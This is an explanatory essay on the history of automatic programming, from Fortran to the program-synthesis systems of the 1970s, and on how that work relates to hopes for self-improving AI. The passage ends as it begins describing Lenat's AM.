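# Automatic programming as a route to self-improving AI, and why the field declined after the early 1980s

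## What is automatic programming, and why was it expected to produce self-improving machines?

Automatic programming means making a computer produce a program, called the target program, from a specification that is easier to give than the program itself. The specification can be a set of logical formulas, a few examples of inputs with the right outputs, a dialogue with the user, or a paragraph of ordinary English. Much of the later work is called program synthesis, a narrower term usually used when a machine can check the result against the specification.

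People have always wanted automatic programming partly because programming is slow and expensive. Artificial intelligence gave them another reason. An intelligent machine is itself a program, so a machine that could write programs might write new parts for itself, or a better version of itself. J. Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, looked back on this hope at a low point. He argued that research on automatic programming had withered soon after about 1980, and that the one strong line of research left had reached a limit. Whether he was right depends partly on the meaning of "automatic programming", which has changed considerably.

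### From machine code to statements of purpose

In the 1950s, "automatic programming" covered tools that programmers now take for granted. In *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers*, Grace Hopper (1955) said that every problem passes through analysis, programming, coding, debugging, production running and evaluation. She said "automatic coding" would cut the cost of turning the elementary steps of a solution into machine instructions, but the computer itself could not help with the analysis.

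Two years later IBM had Fortran, a language close to ordinary algebra, and a compiler, which is a program that translates such a language into the machine's own instructions. In *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957) wrote about the benefits if IBM's 704 computer could "code problems for itself", and they called the programmer's formulas a specification. In the one job they describe in detail, a programmer took a one-day course, wrote 47 Fortran statements in four hours, and got back about 1,000 machine instructions after six minutes. The output was wrong, but the program worked after he found and rewrote the faulty statement. He guessed that the coding alone might have taken three days by hand. The team chose this example and admit that a single case is seldom a good measure. But a year later, in *Automatic Programming*, John Backus (1958) put the saving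 in programming and debugging at about four to one, and thought that Fortran produced over half of the instructions then being written for some sixty 704 installations.

Compilers were once called automatic programming, but they lost the name because they worked so well. Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, call the field a moving target and say that it achieved much of its original aim long ago. According to *Automatic Programming*, a page of course notes from the University of Texas at Austin, "automatic" has meant "more automatic than current practice". This affects any account of the field's decline, because if a technique stops being called automatic programming as soon as it works, the work that keeps the name will always look like a record of failure.

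Jerome Feldman's *Automatic Programming* (February 1972) described a "revival of interest" in the field, whose goal was now to have computers design algorithms. *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, a proposal from the research institute SRI, argued that assemblers, compilers and optimizers had already taken over some of the work of programming. People still designed the algorithms, but it seemed inevitable that computers would take over this chore too.

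Robert Balzer (1973), in *A Global View of Automatic Programming*, described the change as a movement from saying how to do something towards saying what one wants. He saw a continuum from machine language to a bare statement of the starting situation and the goal. His own definition of automatic programming is close to the goal end. The user describes the problem entirely in the terms of its own domain, such as accounting, without mentioning arrays, lists or other computer science concepts. The system then finds a solution in those terms and turns it into an efficient program. Balzer divided the work into four phases: acquiring the problem, transforming it into a process, checking with the user that the process is the one they want, and automatic coding. Fortran had dealt with part of the last phase. The rest of the work is roughly what Hopper had called analysis and left to people.

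Rich and Waters call the most extreme version of this ambition the "cocktail party" description. In it, a user who knows nothing about programming writes a brief requirement, and a system with no knowledge of the user's field produces an efficient program without further human help. They thought this description rested on faulty assumptions and observed that every approach of their day had given up at least one part of it.

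### Specification, search and heuristic in a small case

Rich and Waters illustrate specifications with a function that reads a string of characters and, if the string holds an octal (base-eight) number, returns its value in decimal. Their English specification takes two sentences, and the target program takes seventeen lines of Pascal. The English leaves some details open, such as whether the number may have a minus sign.

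A two-digit version is small enough to work through by hand. The digits are *a* and *b*, and two examples specify the function, which should turn 17 into 15 and 20 into 16. The system builds formulas from *a*, *b* and the constant 8, with repeats allowed, using exactly two operations, each an addition or a multiplication. There are 216 ways to write such a formula, and these make up the search space. The simplest possible system tries them one after another and keeps any that fit both examples.

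A slightly better system first tries the formulas that use *a*, *b* and 8 exactly once each, because the answer probably needs both digits and the base. There are only 48 of these. A rule of thumb like this for choosing what to try first is called a heuristic. This one would be wrong for some other problems, but here it saves most of the work.

The search finds 8 × *a* + *b*, which is correct. It also finds *a* × (8 + *b*), which fits both examples but is wrong, since it returns 18 instead of 17 when given 21. The problem is that the specification contained too few examples, and a third would fix it. An automatic programming system can therefore fail in two separate ways. It can fail to find a program that meets the specification, or it can find one that meets the specification but isn't what the user wanted.

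### The link to self-improvement

Alan Turing (1950) came to the idea by estimating how long it would take to program an intelligent machine by hand. He supposed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a human in typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people could write the whole program in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable".

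Turing's method was to write a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would contain little mechanism, and then to educate it. He did not expect the first version to be right, so an experimenter would teach one version, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with changes to the program as mutations and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to fix it, instead of waiting for a lucky accident. He also described learning as a search for behaviour that would satisfy the teacher.

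In this scheme a person improves the design and the machine only learns. Elsewhere in the same paper, Turing went further and wrote that a machine could help make up its own programs, predict the effect of alterations in its own structure, and modify its programs after observing the results of its own behaviour. He called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". He compared what might follow to an atomic pile, where the disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away if the pile is below critical size but keeps growing if it is above. He thought that most human minds are subcritical, producing on average less than one idea in response to each idea put to them, and that a few are supercritical. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too. He offered no proof, and said that the comparison was meant to produce belief rather than to convince by argument.

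Five years later, self-improvement was on the founding agenda of artificial intelligence. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) listed seven aspects of the problem for ten people to study over two months. The fifth was self-improvement, which they covered in three sentences. They wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably carry out activities that could be called self-improvement, that people had proposed some schemes for this, which they did not name, and that the question could probably be studied abstractly as well. Under the first aspect, they said the major obstacle to simulating the higher functions of the brain was "our inability to write programs" that make full use of existing machines. Under the fourth, they noted that if a machine can test an answer, the problem can be solved by trying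 all possible answers in order, but that this is inefficient.

The proposal does not connect these items, but together they make automatic programming look like the obvious next step, since it would relieve the shortage of programs and give the machine a way to improve itself. Later researchers did make the connection. Alan Biermann, who worked on automatic programming in the 1970s, remarked that people thought it was a necessary part of any intelligent system.

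The reasoning was roughly that a program's abilities depend on its code, so a program that can write code to a specification can add an ability it lacks, provided it can specify that ability. If it can also write a better program-writer, later additions become easier and the gains may compound. But self-improvement requires more than programming skill. The system must also notice what it lacks and be able to tell whether the new code is an improvement. In the octal example, a person did both by choosing the problem and giving the right answers.

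### Hall's argument

After half a century of attempts, many researchers doubted that such gains could keep compounding. Hall reports that learning systems meant to improve themselves had repeatedly stalled at a disappointingly low level. People in artificial intelligence and cognitive science generalized from these cases to a dictum they call the "bootstrap fallacy", which holds that the idea of a machine improving itself without bound is a fallacy.

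Hall discusses automatic programming in a few sentences of his evidence for this dictum. He says that writing more code is the most obvious way for an intelligent program to extend its capabilities. Automatic programming was a strong subfield for the first quarter-century of artificial intelligence, but it languished in the early 1980s and has largely disappeared. Its only strong remnant is genetic programming, which breeds programs by random variation and selection, guided by a score. Genetic programming meets the same complexity ceiling as AM and EURISKO, two discovery programs by Douglas Lenat that began well and then stalled. A complexity ceiling is the size or intricacy of program beyond which a search method stops finding improvements that work.

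The support for these claims is uneven. Hall cites the *Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, which gave the subject a long chapter, as evidence of the field's early strength. He supports his account of the decline with a footnote giving a colleague's view that specifications require too much knowledge of the world. He cites no source for the claim that genetic programming reaches a limit.

Hall sets out the case against unbounded self-improvement in order to answer it, though he does not believe in the bootstrap fallacy. He uses "universality" for the disputed level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit. The case against it includes the record of failed systems, the fact that animals' learning always stops somewhere, and inductive bias, the built-in preference for some conclusions over others that every learner needs. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow,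 while a weak one leaves the learner unable to solve sizeable problems.

Hall replies that evolution also searches and builds structures, and that each structure enlarges the space left to search. By the reasoning applied to AM, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life. Cells also reproduce themselves, which no factory does, and he notes that John von Neumann studied self-reproduction because he was looking for machines that could cross a "complexity barrier".

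Hall finds an argument from science most persuasive. An individual scientist is limited by a slow memory, ageing and death, and may get stuck in a mistaken way of seeing things. The scientific community does not share these limits. Its members try out different biases until some match the structure of the world, and Hall sees no upper bound on what it may learn in the long run. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines. Hall concludes that unbounded improvement is possible, and that the past failures show only that the systems tried so far fell below the necessary level.

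This is an effective reply to the claim of impossibility, but it is weaker as a proof. Modern science has shown no bound so far, but four centuries is a short time and a bound may still exist. The argument also gives no reason to think that automatic programming, as anyone practised it by 2007, would lead to such a community. Hall himself called automatic programming one of the most poorly developed subfields of artificial intelligence and expected the early human-level systems to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". He inferred that any takeoff would be slower than others feared, since it would have to wait for a whole community of machines at the level of research scientists.

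### Four things that "writing its own code" can mean

Hall's phrase about extending capabilities by writing more code covers several different achievements, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. The octal example can show the differences.

A system can write a useful program without improving itself. For example, it can find 8 × *a* + *b* and remain unchanged afterwards. The Fortran compiler produced thousands of programs without becoming a better compiler.

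A system can add to its own tools. Suppose it stores the two-digit formula as a ready-made block. It then needs only two uses of the block to handle three-digit numbers, whereas a search from scratch would have to find a formula with four operations. This is self-improvement in the ordinary sense, a lasting change a system makes to itself that improves its later performance. Fortran II had a limited version of this. Backus describes how a user could add a compiled subprogram to the library for later programs to call, though a person decided what was worth keeping.

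A system may change the part that does the improving. In the example, that part is the heuristic about which formulas to try first, along with the procedure that applies it. A system that found a better heuristic for itself would do better on every later problem, including finding further heuristics. Self-improvement of this kind is called recursive. Ordinary genetic programming is not recursive in this sense, because the standard method keeps the breeding procedure the same while the programs change. Yampolskiy (2015) places it among systems that optimize software against a well-understood fitness function, the score that decides which programs survive. Even a system that rewrites its own methods has some fixed layer underneath. *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming* (2009) notes that programs also control such changes, so the regress has to end at some level, and that each added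 level increases flexibility but reduces stability. In 1950 Turing discussed the same puzzle of how a machine's rules can change if they describe everything it will ever do. He answered that learning alters only rules of a less ambitious kind, and suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel.

Finally, a system may build a successor, a separate and complete system that takes its place. Hall shows that this need not produce improvement, even though it sounds like the most powerful of the four. If humans can build a machine equal to themselves, that machine can build another of the same level, and so on, but this does not imply that any machine will be better than the last. Greater speed would not necessarily remove a machine's limits either. Hall expected that, ten years after the first human-level system, the same software would run a thousand times as fast on hardware of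 the same cost. Such a machine could read and fully understand a book in one second, but there might still be things it could never learn.

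## How did the systems of the 1970s turn a description into a program?

The octal example needed only a formula. Most useful programs also choose between cases and repeat steps, so a system that writes them has to work out where conditionals and repetition belong. Researchers in the 1970s tried to get this information from logical proofs, examples of what the program should do, rules that record what programmers know, and conversation with the user. They were trying to build systems that could write useful programs, not systems that could improve themselves. This was a more modest goal, but a system has to meet it before it can improve itself by programming.

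Most of these systems produced programs in Lisp, the usual language of artificial intelligence at the time. Lisp programs work mainly on lists, which they split into a head (the first element) and a tail (the list of all the other elements). They usually repeat a step by recursion, in which a function calls itself on a smaller input.

### Reading a program off a proof

A user who specifies a program in logic states what must be true of the output for any given input. For a sorting program, the output must contain the same elements as the input, in increasing order. The theorem to prove is then that every input has an output that meets the condition. An indirect proof may show that this output exists without identifying it, but a constructive proof gives a method for finding it, and that method is a program.

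In *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (1969), Cordell Green tried to turn descriptions into programs with QA3, a theorem prover at SRI. QA3 assumed the theorem was false and combined this assumption with known facts until it reached a contradiction, a method known as resolution. Green added a slot beside the assumption, and QA3 filled it with the answer as the proof progressed.

In one of his small examples, a robot can push an object from *b* to *c* and from *c* to *d*. The object starts at *b*, and the goal is to get it to *d*. QA3 first assumes that the object never gets to *d*. Then the object can never be at *c*, because one push would move it to *d*, and QA3 records that push in the slot. By the same reasoning, the object can never be at *b*, and QA3 adds the push from *b* to *c*. But the object is at *b*, so the assumption is false. This completes the proof, and the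 two pushes in the slot are the plan.

A program needs a conditional when the facts leave more than one outcome possible. Green described a machine that starts at *a* and has an action *i* that takes it to either *b* or *c*. It can reach its goal from *b* with action *j*, and from *c* with action *k*. QA3 could prove that the goal was reachable, but its answer was "*i* then *j*, or *i* then *k*", which isn't a usable program. Green then added facts about a conditional operation and about a test of where the machine is. With these, the two cases of the proof became the two branches of a conditional, and the answer was to do *i*, then do *j* if at *b* and *k* otherwise.

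QA3's first sorting program handled a pair of different numbers. The specification defined the output as the input if the first number was smaller, and as the input reversed otherwise. QA3 used this and a few facts about Lisp to construct a correct program with one conditional. The result isn't very impressive, because the specification already gave the right output for both cases and QA3 mostly had to translate it.

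Sorting a list of any length is harder because the program has to repeat steps. A proof that covers every length needs mathematical induction. It must show that the claim holds for the empty list, and that it holds for any other list if it holds for that list's tail (the list without its first element). Induction in the proof corresponds to recursion in the program. Green had to supply the induction to QA3 by hand. In his question, he named the function "sort", gave it one input, and included the assumption that it already worked on the tail. He had also divided the problem in advance by specifying a separate function, "merge", that inserts a number into a sorted list.

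Even with this help QA3 did not find the program in a reasonable time, though Green found a proof himself using the same rules. After he restated the problem with different axioms, QA3 succeeded:

```
sort(x) = if x is empty then the empty list
          else merge(head(x), sort(tail(x)))
```

This was the most advanced program in the paper, and Green acknowledged obstacles to producing larger ones. The user had to carefully formulate the right induction axiom for each recursive function. QA3 also made no distinction between facts about the problem and facts about Lisp, so it wasted effort on useless combinations of them. On hard problems, success depended on how well someone had chosen the axioms and the search strategy. Users who wanted a new strategy had to program it, which took from a few minutes to several days. In 1969, Green only planned for QA3 to eventually write simple strategies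 of its own, which would have changed the part of the system that does the improving.

At the same conference, Waldinger and Lee (1969) presented PROW, which kept the two kinds of fact apart. Its proof dealt only with the problem, and a separate component turned the proof into Lisp. A user could replace this component to get programs in another language. Waldinger and Lee wrote that PROW's programs contain no logical errors and need no debugging. This is true in the sense that a program must meet its specification, but the specification may still describe the wrong thing.

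In *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, SRI itself called the performance of this first generation of theorem-proving program writers "unimpressive" compared with a human's. It attributed this partly to the weakness of theorem provers and partly to the unnatural language in which people had to state the theorems.

### Letting the recursion appear by itself

Zohar Manna of Stanford and Richard Waldinger of SRI spent several years deriving simple programs by hand, looking for steps that kept coming up. *Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1977) describes the resulting system, DEDALUS. It repeatedly replaced pieces of the specification with equivalent ones until only expressions executable in a Lisp-like language remained, rather than searching for a proof of one large theorem.

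Their simplest example is a function called "lessall", which tests whether a number *x* is less than every member of a list *l*. The specification is hardly more than that sentence: compute *x* < all(*l*). The target language has no "all", so DEDALUS has to get rid of it. Two of its rules apply to "all":

- Any property holds for all members of *l* if *l* is empty.
- If *l* is not empty, a property holds for all its members when it holds for the head and for all members of the tail.

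DEDALUS first tries the rule for empty lists, which it can use only if it proves that *l* is empty. It can't prove or disprove this, because *l* is an input and could be any list. When DEDALUS can neither prove nor disprove a condition, and the target language can test that condition, it introduces a conditional and solves the two cases separately. If *l* is empty, the answer is "true".

If *l* is not empty, the other rule turns the goal into two parts, *x* < head(*l*) and *x* < all(tail(*l*)). A Lisp program can compute the comparison with the head directly. The remaining part still contains "all", but it is the original goal over again, with tail(*l*) in the place of *l*. A program for the original goal is exactly what DEDALUS is building, so it inserts a call to that program. Before doing so it checks that tail(*l*) is a permitted input and that the calls must come to an end, which they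 do because the tail is always shorter than the list. The finished program is:

```
lessall(x, l) = if l is empty then true
                else x < head(l) and lessall(x, tail(l))
```

Given 3 and the list (5 4), the program compares 3 with 5, calls itself on the list (4), compares 3 with 4, calls itself on the empty list and returns "true". Nobody told DEDALUS to use recursion or wrote an induction axiom for this function. The recursive call corresponds to the assumption, in a proof by induction, that the claim already holds for the tail of the list. This is an advance on QA3, where Green had to supply that assumption in the question.

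Proving that a program will stop can take more work than the rest of the derivation. Manna and Waldinger also derived a program for the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. One recursive call swaps the two numbers, and another subtracts the smaller from the larger. Either call would be safe alone, but together they might undo each other's progress and run for ever. DEDALUS first looks for an ordering in which the swap makes the inputs "smaller", and finds one that compares only the first number. This ordering fails for the subtraction, which leaves the first number unchanged. The system then changes the ordering to compare the second numbers when the first are equal. Both calls now make the inputs smaller, and a pair of non-negative whole numbers cannot keep getting smaller in this ordering for ever, so the program must stop.

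The subtraction came from a rule that the common divisors of *v* and *w* are also the common divisors of *v* and *w* − *v*, which is the central idea of Euclid's algorithm. Manna and Waldinger note that with three more rules about even and odd numbers, the same method could give a faster algorithm that suits binary machines. The method's builders supplied these facts, and the method found a way to assemble them into a program. The quality of the program therefore depended on which facts the builders had supplied.

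Manna and Waldinger compared their approach with structured programming, a then-fashionable discipline for human programmers. A programmer writing a loop in this style should first choose an invariant, a statement that stays true each time round the loop. For a program that raises *x* to the power *y*, they listed several invariants that looked equally reasonable at the start, but only one led easily to a program. Their own method didn't require choosing an invariant in advance. It used known properties of powers to reduce the goal to smaller powers of *x* × *x*, and introduced recursion only when the original goal turned up again. By their account, Edsger Dijkstra, a leading figure in structured programming, opposed automating the work even if it proved possible, because programmers would lose the enjoyment of it.

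DEDALUS had over a hundred rules, each a small program. It indexed them by the kind of expression they could change, so that it didn't have to try them all. It tried rules in a fixed order of preference, putting those that might finish the job before those that made the goal more complicated. When an attempt failed, it went back to an earlier goal and tried another rule.

The user had to supply a complete specification in a formal language, though not the algorithm, and DEDALUS had to already contain rules for the subject. The programs it wrote were a few lines long. They included three versions of the greatest common divisor, a remainder program, functions that find the largest member of a list or test whether a list is in order, and the union, intersection and Cartesian product of sets. Manna and Waldinger described DEDALUS as a laboratory tool. They did not know whether its way of choosing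 rules would still be adequate with a thousand rules instead of a hundred, or with programs of a few pages instead of a few lines. They had also done nothing to make the resulting programs efficient, and their kind of specification didn't suit a program such as an operating system, which is supposed to keep running and respond to events. They thought programming would be among the last tasks that computers did well.

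DEDALUS had also dropped some useful theorem-proving techniques, while newer theorem provers had become good at induction but could no longer prove that something exists, as program synthesis requires. Manna and Waldinger (1978) reunited the two lines of work in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, a report that became a journal article in 1980. Their method keeps a table in which each row contains a known fact or a goal and, where there is one, the corresponding piece of program. Any substitution in the goal also changes the program beside it.

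Suppose one goal is to find a number *z* that both *a* and *b* divide, and the program beside it returns *z* + 1. One rule is that every nonzero whole number divides 0. To apply it to *a*, the method sets *z* to 0, so the output becomes 0 + 1. The method must then show that *a* is a nonzero whole number and that *b* divides 0. When a goal is reduced to "true", the program beside it is finished if the target language can execute it. The method combines rows that cover opposite cases into a conditional, and it produces a recursive call by assuming that the program works on smaller inputs. "Lessall" used the same steps, but here they are part of a single system of proof.

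Manna and Waldinger's report gave a precise account of which steps are legitimate, but it left aside how a machine would choose its next step, and no implementation existed when they wrote it. They later applied the account to unification, the procedure for making two expressions match, in *Deductive Synthesis Of The Unification Algorithm* (Manna and Waldinger, 1981). Theorem provers that use resolution rely on unification constantly, so a prover able to derive it unaided would have been writing one of its own parts. But Manna and Waldinger worked out this derivation themselves.

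### Inferring a program from examples

A formal specification may be harder to write than the program. Examples are much easier to give, and some systems tried to infer a whole recursive function from a few of them. Phillip Summers's 1977 paper *A Methodology for LISP Program Construction from Examples* described one such system, THESYS, which worked in three stages. For each example, it found a computation that turned the input into the output. It then found tests to tell the examples apart, and finally looked for a relation between each computation and the next.

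Take a function that wraps every member of a list in its own brackets. The user gives four examples:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| | |
| (A) | ((A)) |
| (A B) | ((A) (B)) |
| (A B C) | ((A) (B) (C)) |

In the first stage, the system expresses each output in terms of its input, using only operations that take lists apart and put them together. For the input (A B), the output is the head in brackets, followed by the head of the tail, also in brackets. The letters are all different, so the system can trace each one in the output to its place in the input.

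The next step is to find tests, based on the form of the input, that a program can use to decide which computation to carry out. The shortest input is empty, the next has an empty tail, the one after that has a tail whose tail is empty, and so on.

So far the result is only a record of four separate cases. The important stage is the last one, where the system compares neighbouring computations and looks for a difference that keeps recurring. The output for (A B C) is A in brackets, followed by what the two-letter computation gives for the tail (B C). The output for (A B) is A in brackets, followed by what the one-letter computation gives for (B). The one-letter computation stands in the same relation to the empty case. The tests follow a pattern of their own, since each is the previous test applied to the tail. If both patterns continue for ever, the program is:

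```
wrap(x) = if x is empty then the empty list
          else put (head(x)) in front of wrap(tail(x))
```

As in "lessall", the recursion comes from noticing that the problem contains another instance of itself, but the justification is different. DEDALUS had shown that its recursive call was correct for every permitted input. Here, the system assumes that the pattern in four examples also holds for lists of ten letters, which the examples cannot prove. Summers proved only that certain recurrence relations are equivalent to certain forms of program, so the step from pattern to program is sound if the pattern holds.

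This method does rather little searching. It calculates an explanation for each example and then compares the explanations, whereas a cruder system would generate whole programs and test them. But it covers only a narrow family of functions. The tests in its programs depend on the shape of the list and not on its contents, so it could not produce a function that keeps the even numbers and drops the odd ones. Summers showed in detail how to construct four programs, all recursive list functions.

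*Inferring LISP Programs from Examples* (Shaw, 1975) describes a system called EXAMPLE that had reduced the user's work further by inferring some recursive Lisp functions from a single input-output pair. These included functions with more than one changing argument and functions that needed an auxiliary function. An enormous number of programs fit any one example, so such a system depends heavily on heuristics about which programs people are likely to want.

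Manna and Waldinger were not convinced by this approach. They accepted that examples are natural and easy to give, but thought it too easy to choose ambiguous ones, such as pairs of numbers that fit both subtraction and the remainder after division. They also found the task oddly redundant, since the system has to guess a relation that the user already knows but has no way to state. This criticism is fair for a programmer who can write logic, but it has less force for people who can't, and they were a large part of the reason for wanting automatic programming.

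In Alan Biermann and R. Krishnaswamy's approach, the user shows the intermediate steps of a calculation, known as a trace, as well as its result. For the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18, the trace goes from (12, 18) to (6, 12), then to (0, 6), and ends with 6. This makes it fairly clear that each step replaces the larger number with a remainder. A trace leaves the system much less to guess, but the user must already have an algorithm in mind. Manna and Waldinger made this objection too, and it seems right for methods of this kind in general, because users make their examples less ambiguous by supplying more of the program themselves.

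### Writing down what programmers know

After QA3, Green moved to Stanford and led a project called PSI, which tried to write down programmers' knowledge as rules instead of treating programming as theorem proving. Human programmers know many ordinary facts, such as several ways to store a collection and when each is convenient, and they seldom prove theorems when they write code.

PSI divided the work between acquiring a program and coding it. *Building Program Models Incrementally from Informal Descriptions* (McCune, 1979) describes the Program Model Builder, the module that did most of the acquiring. It received fragments of a description from a conversation in English or from traces, and assembled them into a complete program in a very high-level language of sets and mappings. A fragment might be as small as "A is a collection," which leaves open what A contains, whether it is a set or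 a list, and what the program does with it. Other fragments could settle these questions in whatever order the user preferred.

The builder handled this disorder with two kinds of rule. One kind ran when a new fragment arrived, updated the partial program and noted what was still missing. The other kind ran once the information it needed was in place, and carried out a check or filled in a detail. Together, the rules let the builder supply defaults, ask the user questions and catch inconsistencies. The finished model was already executable, though not necessarily efficient.

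PECOS, a module by David Barstow, turned the model into Lisp using about four hundred rules for elementary symbolic programming. It worked by refinement. At each step, a rule replaced an abstract part of the program with a slightly more concrete one, until the whole program was in Lisp.

A small example shows how refinement works. Suppose the model contains an instruction to test whether every element of collection A is also in collection B. One programming rule replaces this test with a search through A for an element that is not in B. The instruction has now become two smaller ones, to go through A and to test whether each element is in B.

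Neither can become code before someone decides how to store the collections. A linked list is one possibility for A. To go through a linked list, a program keeps hold of the part it has not visited yet, looks at the head, moves on to the tail, and stops when nothing is left. If B is a linked list too, the membership test is another walk of the same kind. The program now has this form:

```
repeat:
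    if A is empty, return true
    if head(A) does not occur in B, return false
    replace A with tail(A)
```

The remaining rules would replace each line with Lisp. But B doesn't have to be a list. Lisp lets a program attach a mark to an item, so the program could mark everything in B and then check each element of A for a mark. If A has 100 elements and B has 1,000, the two-list version may need 100,000 comparisons, while the version with marks needs 1,000 steps to set them and at most 100 to check them. PECOS had rules for both kinds of representation and could produce several programs from one abstract algorithm. Another module, Elaine Kant's LIBRA, estimated their efficiency to help choose between them.

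Most of the possible steps in QA3's search led nowhere, whereas many of the alternatives in refinement lead to a working program, and the main question is which runs well. But refinement does not prove the program correct. It is only as reliable as the rules, and the system can use only the techniques that someone has included.

PECOS implemented algorithms for sorting, graph problems and simple number theory. The Program Model Builder, working with the rest of PSI, helped produce what McCune called moderately complex programs for symbolic computation. PSI thus went well beyond the few lines that DEDALUS could produce, but it could not work from a bare statement of purpose, as DEDALUS could. McCune assumed that PSI's users would be programmers, and wrote that their specifications still had to be algorithmic. In the example above, a person had decided to compare A with B. PSI automated the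 part of programming between a clear idea of the method and finished code.

### PUP6 and the thirty-page program

A few years before McCune's thesis, Douglas Lenat worried that the field was working on programs that were too small. He thought that writing a ten-line program after five minutes of conversation only superficially resembled writing a hundred-page program after five hours. He partially implemented a system called PUP6 to find out what happens at the larger scale, and described it in *Synthesis of Large Programs from Specific Dialogues* (Lenat, 1975).

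He chose programs for inductive inference, which find a general rule from particular cases. He first considered programs that continue a sequence of numbers, but dropped them as too easy. People know only a few tricks for continuing sequences, so even a rigid program-writing system might produce many programs that did this better than people. He settled on a simplified version of a program by Patrick Winston that learns concepts such as "arch" from descriptions of scenes.

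The target program, CF (for "concept formation"), keeps a model of every concept it has encountered. A model lists the features that a scene must have, must not have, and may have. For an arch, two blocks must support a third and must not touch each other, and one of them may be green. CF names a new scene by comparing it with its models. If it wrongly names a scene "arch", it makes the arch model stricter, for instance by requiring an optional feature that the scene lacked.

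To design PUP6, Lenat first simulated the conversation he wanted. One person played the user, and another played an intelligent programming system and wrote the program. The second person's careful notes became a step-by-step account of the reasoning behind each reply, including the false starts. PUP6 was then supposed to write CF, hold the same conversation, and go through the same reasoning. Lenat insisted on the reasoning because he feared building a system that wrote CF but was too unintelligent to teach him anything.

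PUP6 consisted of a hundred modules that he called BEINGs, each handling a narrow task such as inserting an item, making a test or partitioning a set. Every BEING had the same set of about thirty slots for information such as what it did, what effects it could bring about, and how to write a more specialized version of it. When the BEING in control called for a task, the system searched all the others for ones that could do it. It ranked the candidates by their relevance and the resources they would use, then ran them in order until one succeeded.

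In one part of the conversation that led to code, PUP6 needed a condition for when a comparison between a scene and a model should fail. The user typed that it fails when any feature of the model is incompatible with the features of the scene. The BEING for contradictions recognized the phrase, and PUP6 prompted the user to name a special version of that BEING's test. The user chose IMPOSS. PUP6 put off the details, as it did with most decisions, because later information might settle them.

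When PUP6 came back to IMPOSS, it offered the user three kinds of contradiction, for features with a probability of zero, one, or something in between, and the user wanted all three. PUP6 drafted a conditional with three branches and removed the last test, since a probability that is neither zero nor one must lie between them. Another BEING proposed keeping each model's features in three separate lists. The user agreed and named them MUSTNOT, MUST and MAY. The final code was short. A MUSTNOT feature causes a contradiction if it is in the scene, a MUST feature causes one if it is missing, and a MAY feature never does.

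The central idea of CF, the threefold division, was already in PUP6's contradiction specialist, and Lenat had written every BEING in the original pool by hand. A reader of the transcript might miss this and think that PUP6 had invented the idea. By Lenat's own account, the user's answers also determined much of the final code.

PUP6 wrote CF, which came to about 30 pages. It also wrote a 20-page program that infers the grammar of a language from examples, and a 7-page program that stores and retrieves records such as airline reservations. These were very large programs for the field, but handwritten versions would have taken only about six, four and one pages respectively. Much of the extra length came from PUP6 writing its output as new BEINGs, with all their slots. As an unplanned benefit, a user could interrupt CF while it was running and ask what it was doing and why.

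PUP6 was 200 pages long. It took an hour of processor time to produce CF, printing about 300,000 characters while the user typed about 4,000. Of its hundred BEINGs, 39 took part in writing all three programs and 19 took part in none. So some of its programming knowledge was general rather than specific to CF. But the other two programs, whose conversations Lenat had not studied in advance, needed new BEINGs, and only someone who knew PUP6 in detail could add them.

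The conversation was the weakest part. PUP6 could interpret each point only in wording close to that of the original dialogue. Only one person ever used it successfully, and that person had to know Lisp and computer science, have the exact behaviour of CF in mind, and make no mistakes. After PUP6 had written the record-keeping program, a user could complain that the program deleted only one reservation at a time, and PUP6 would correct this. But only one exact sentence worked, and PUP6 misinterpreted it if the user changed it even slightly.

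Lenat knew from the start that a useful system would have to cope with different users and different conversations, but he left this out of the design and later called the omission a crippling deficit. Better handling of English would have solved only part of the problem. Users lost their place, forgot things and changed their minds during a session that lasted hours. They also differed in how much they wanted the system to infer for itself, and the same person might want more at one moment and less at the next. Lenat suggested a dial to control this. At one end the system would check even trivial conclusions with the user, and at the other it would write a whole program after a few remarks and wait for complaints. He concluded that these difficulties seemed inherent in writing large programs from informal descriptions.

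When he gave his reasons for choosing inductive inference, he remarked that a superhuman program of this kind, if anyone ever wrote one, could itself contribute to automatic programming. He added that this was "humorous in the seventies, but may be commonplace someday". He was partly serious, because at the end of the paper he listed better automatic programming systems among the programs that people could not write alone. He expected these systems to level off in size while the programs they wrote kept growing, eventually becoming larger and more complex than the systems themselves.

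Lenat wrote that an ideal system would read a sample conversation and change itself so that it could hold that conversation, but he had not designed BEINGs for this. If asked to write a part of itself, PUP6 would have produced nothing, because it treated its existing BEINGs as a language that was already available and wrote only what was new. CF, the largest program it produced, could learn what an arch is but could not write programs as PUP6 did.

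## Did any program of that period improve itself?

Lenat was unhappy with PUP6 even though it had written CF. He thought he had learned little from it, because knowing exactly what result a program should reach makes it too easy to get there. According to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, he decided to write a program with no predetermined result, and chose research in elementary mathematics as its subject. This program, AM (1976), the Automated Mathematician, built new concepts out of old ones. Its successor, EURISKO, could also change the rules that guided its work. In 1984 a doctoral student named Michael Perry wrote a program to improve a copy of itself. AM, EURISKO and Perry's program all improved themselves to some degree, but none set off the runaway growth that Turing had wondered about.

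### How AM got from sets to prime numbers

AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and union. Each concept was a frame, a record with named slots. The slots held information such as the concept's known examples, its more general and more specialized relatives, and a numerical rating of its worth. The most important slot held the definition, a short Lisp program that tested whether an object was an example of the concept. Many of the other slots were empty at first. AM was designed to fill them and to create new concepts when there was a reason to.

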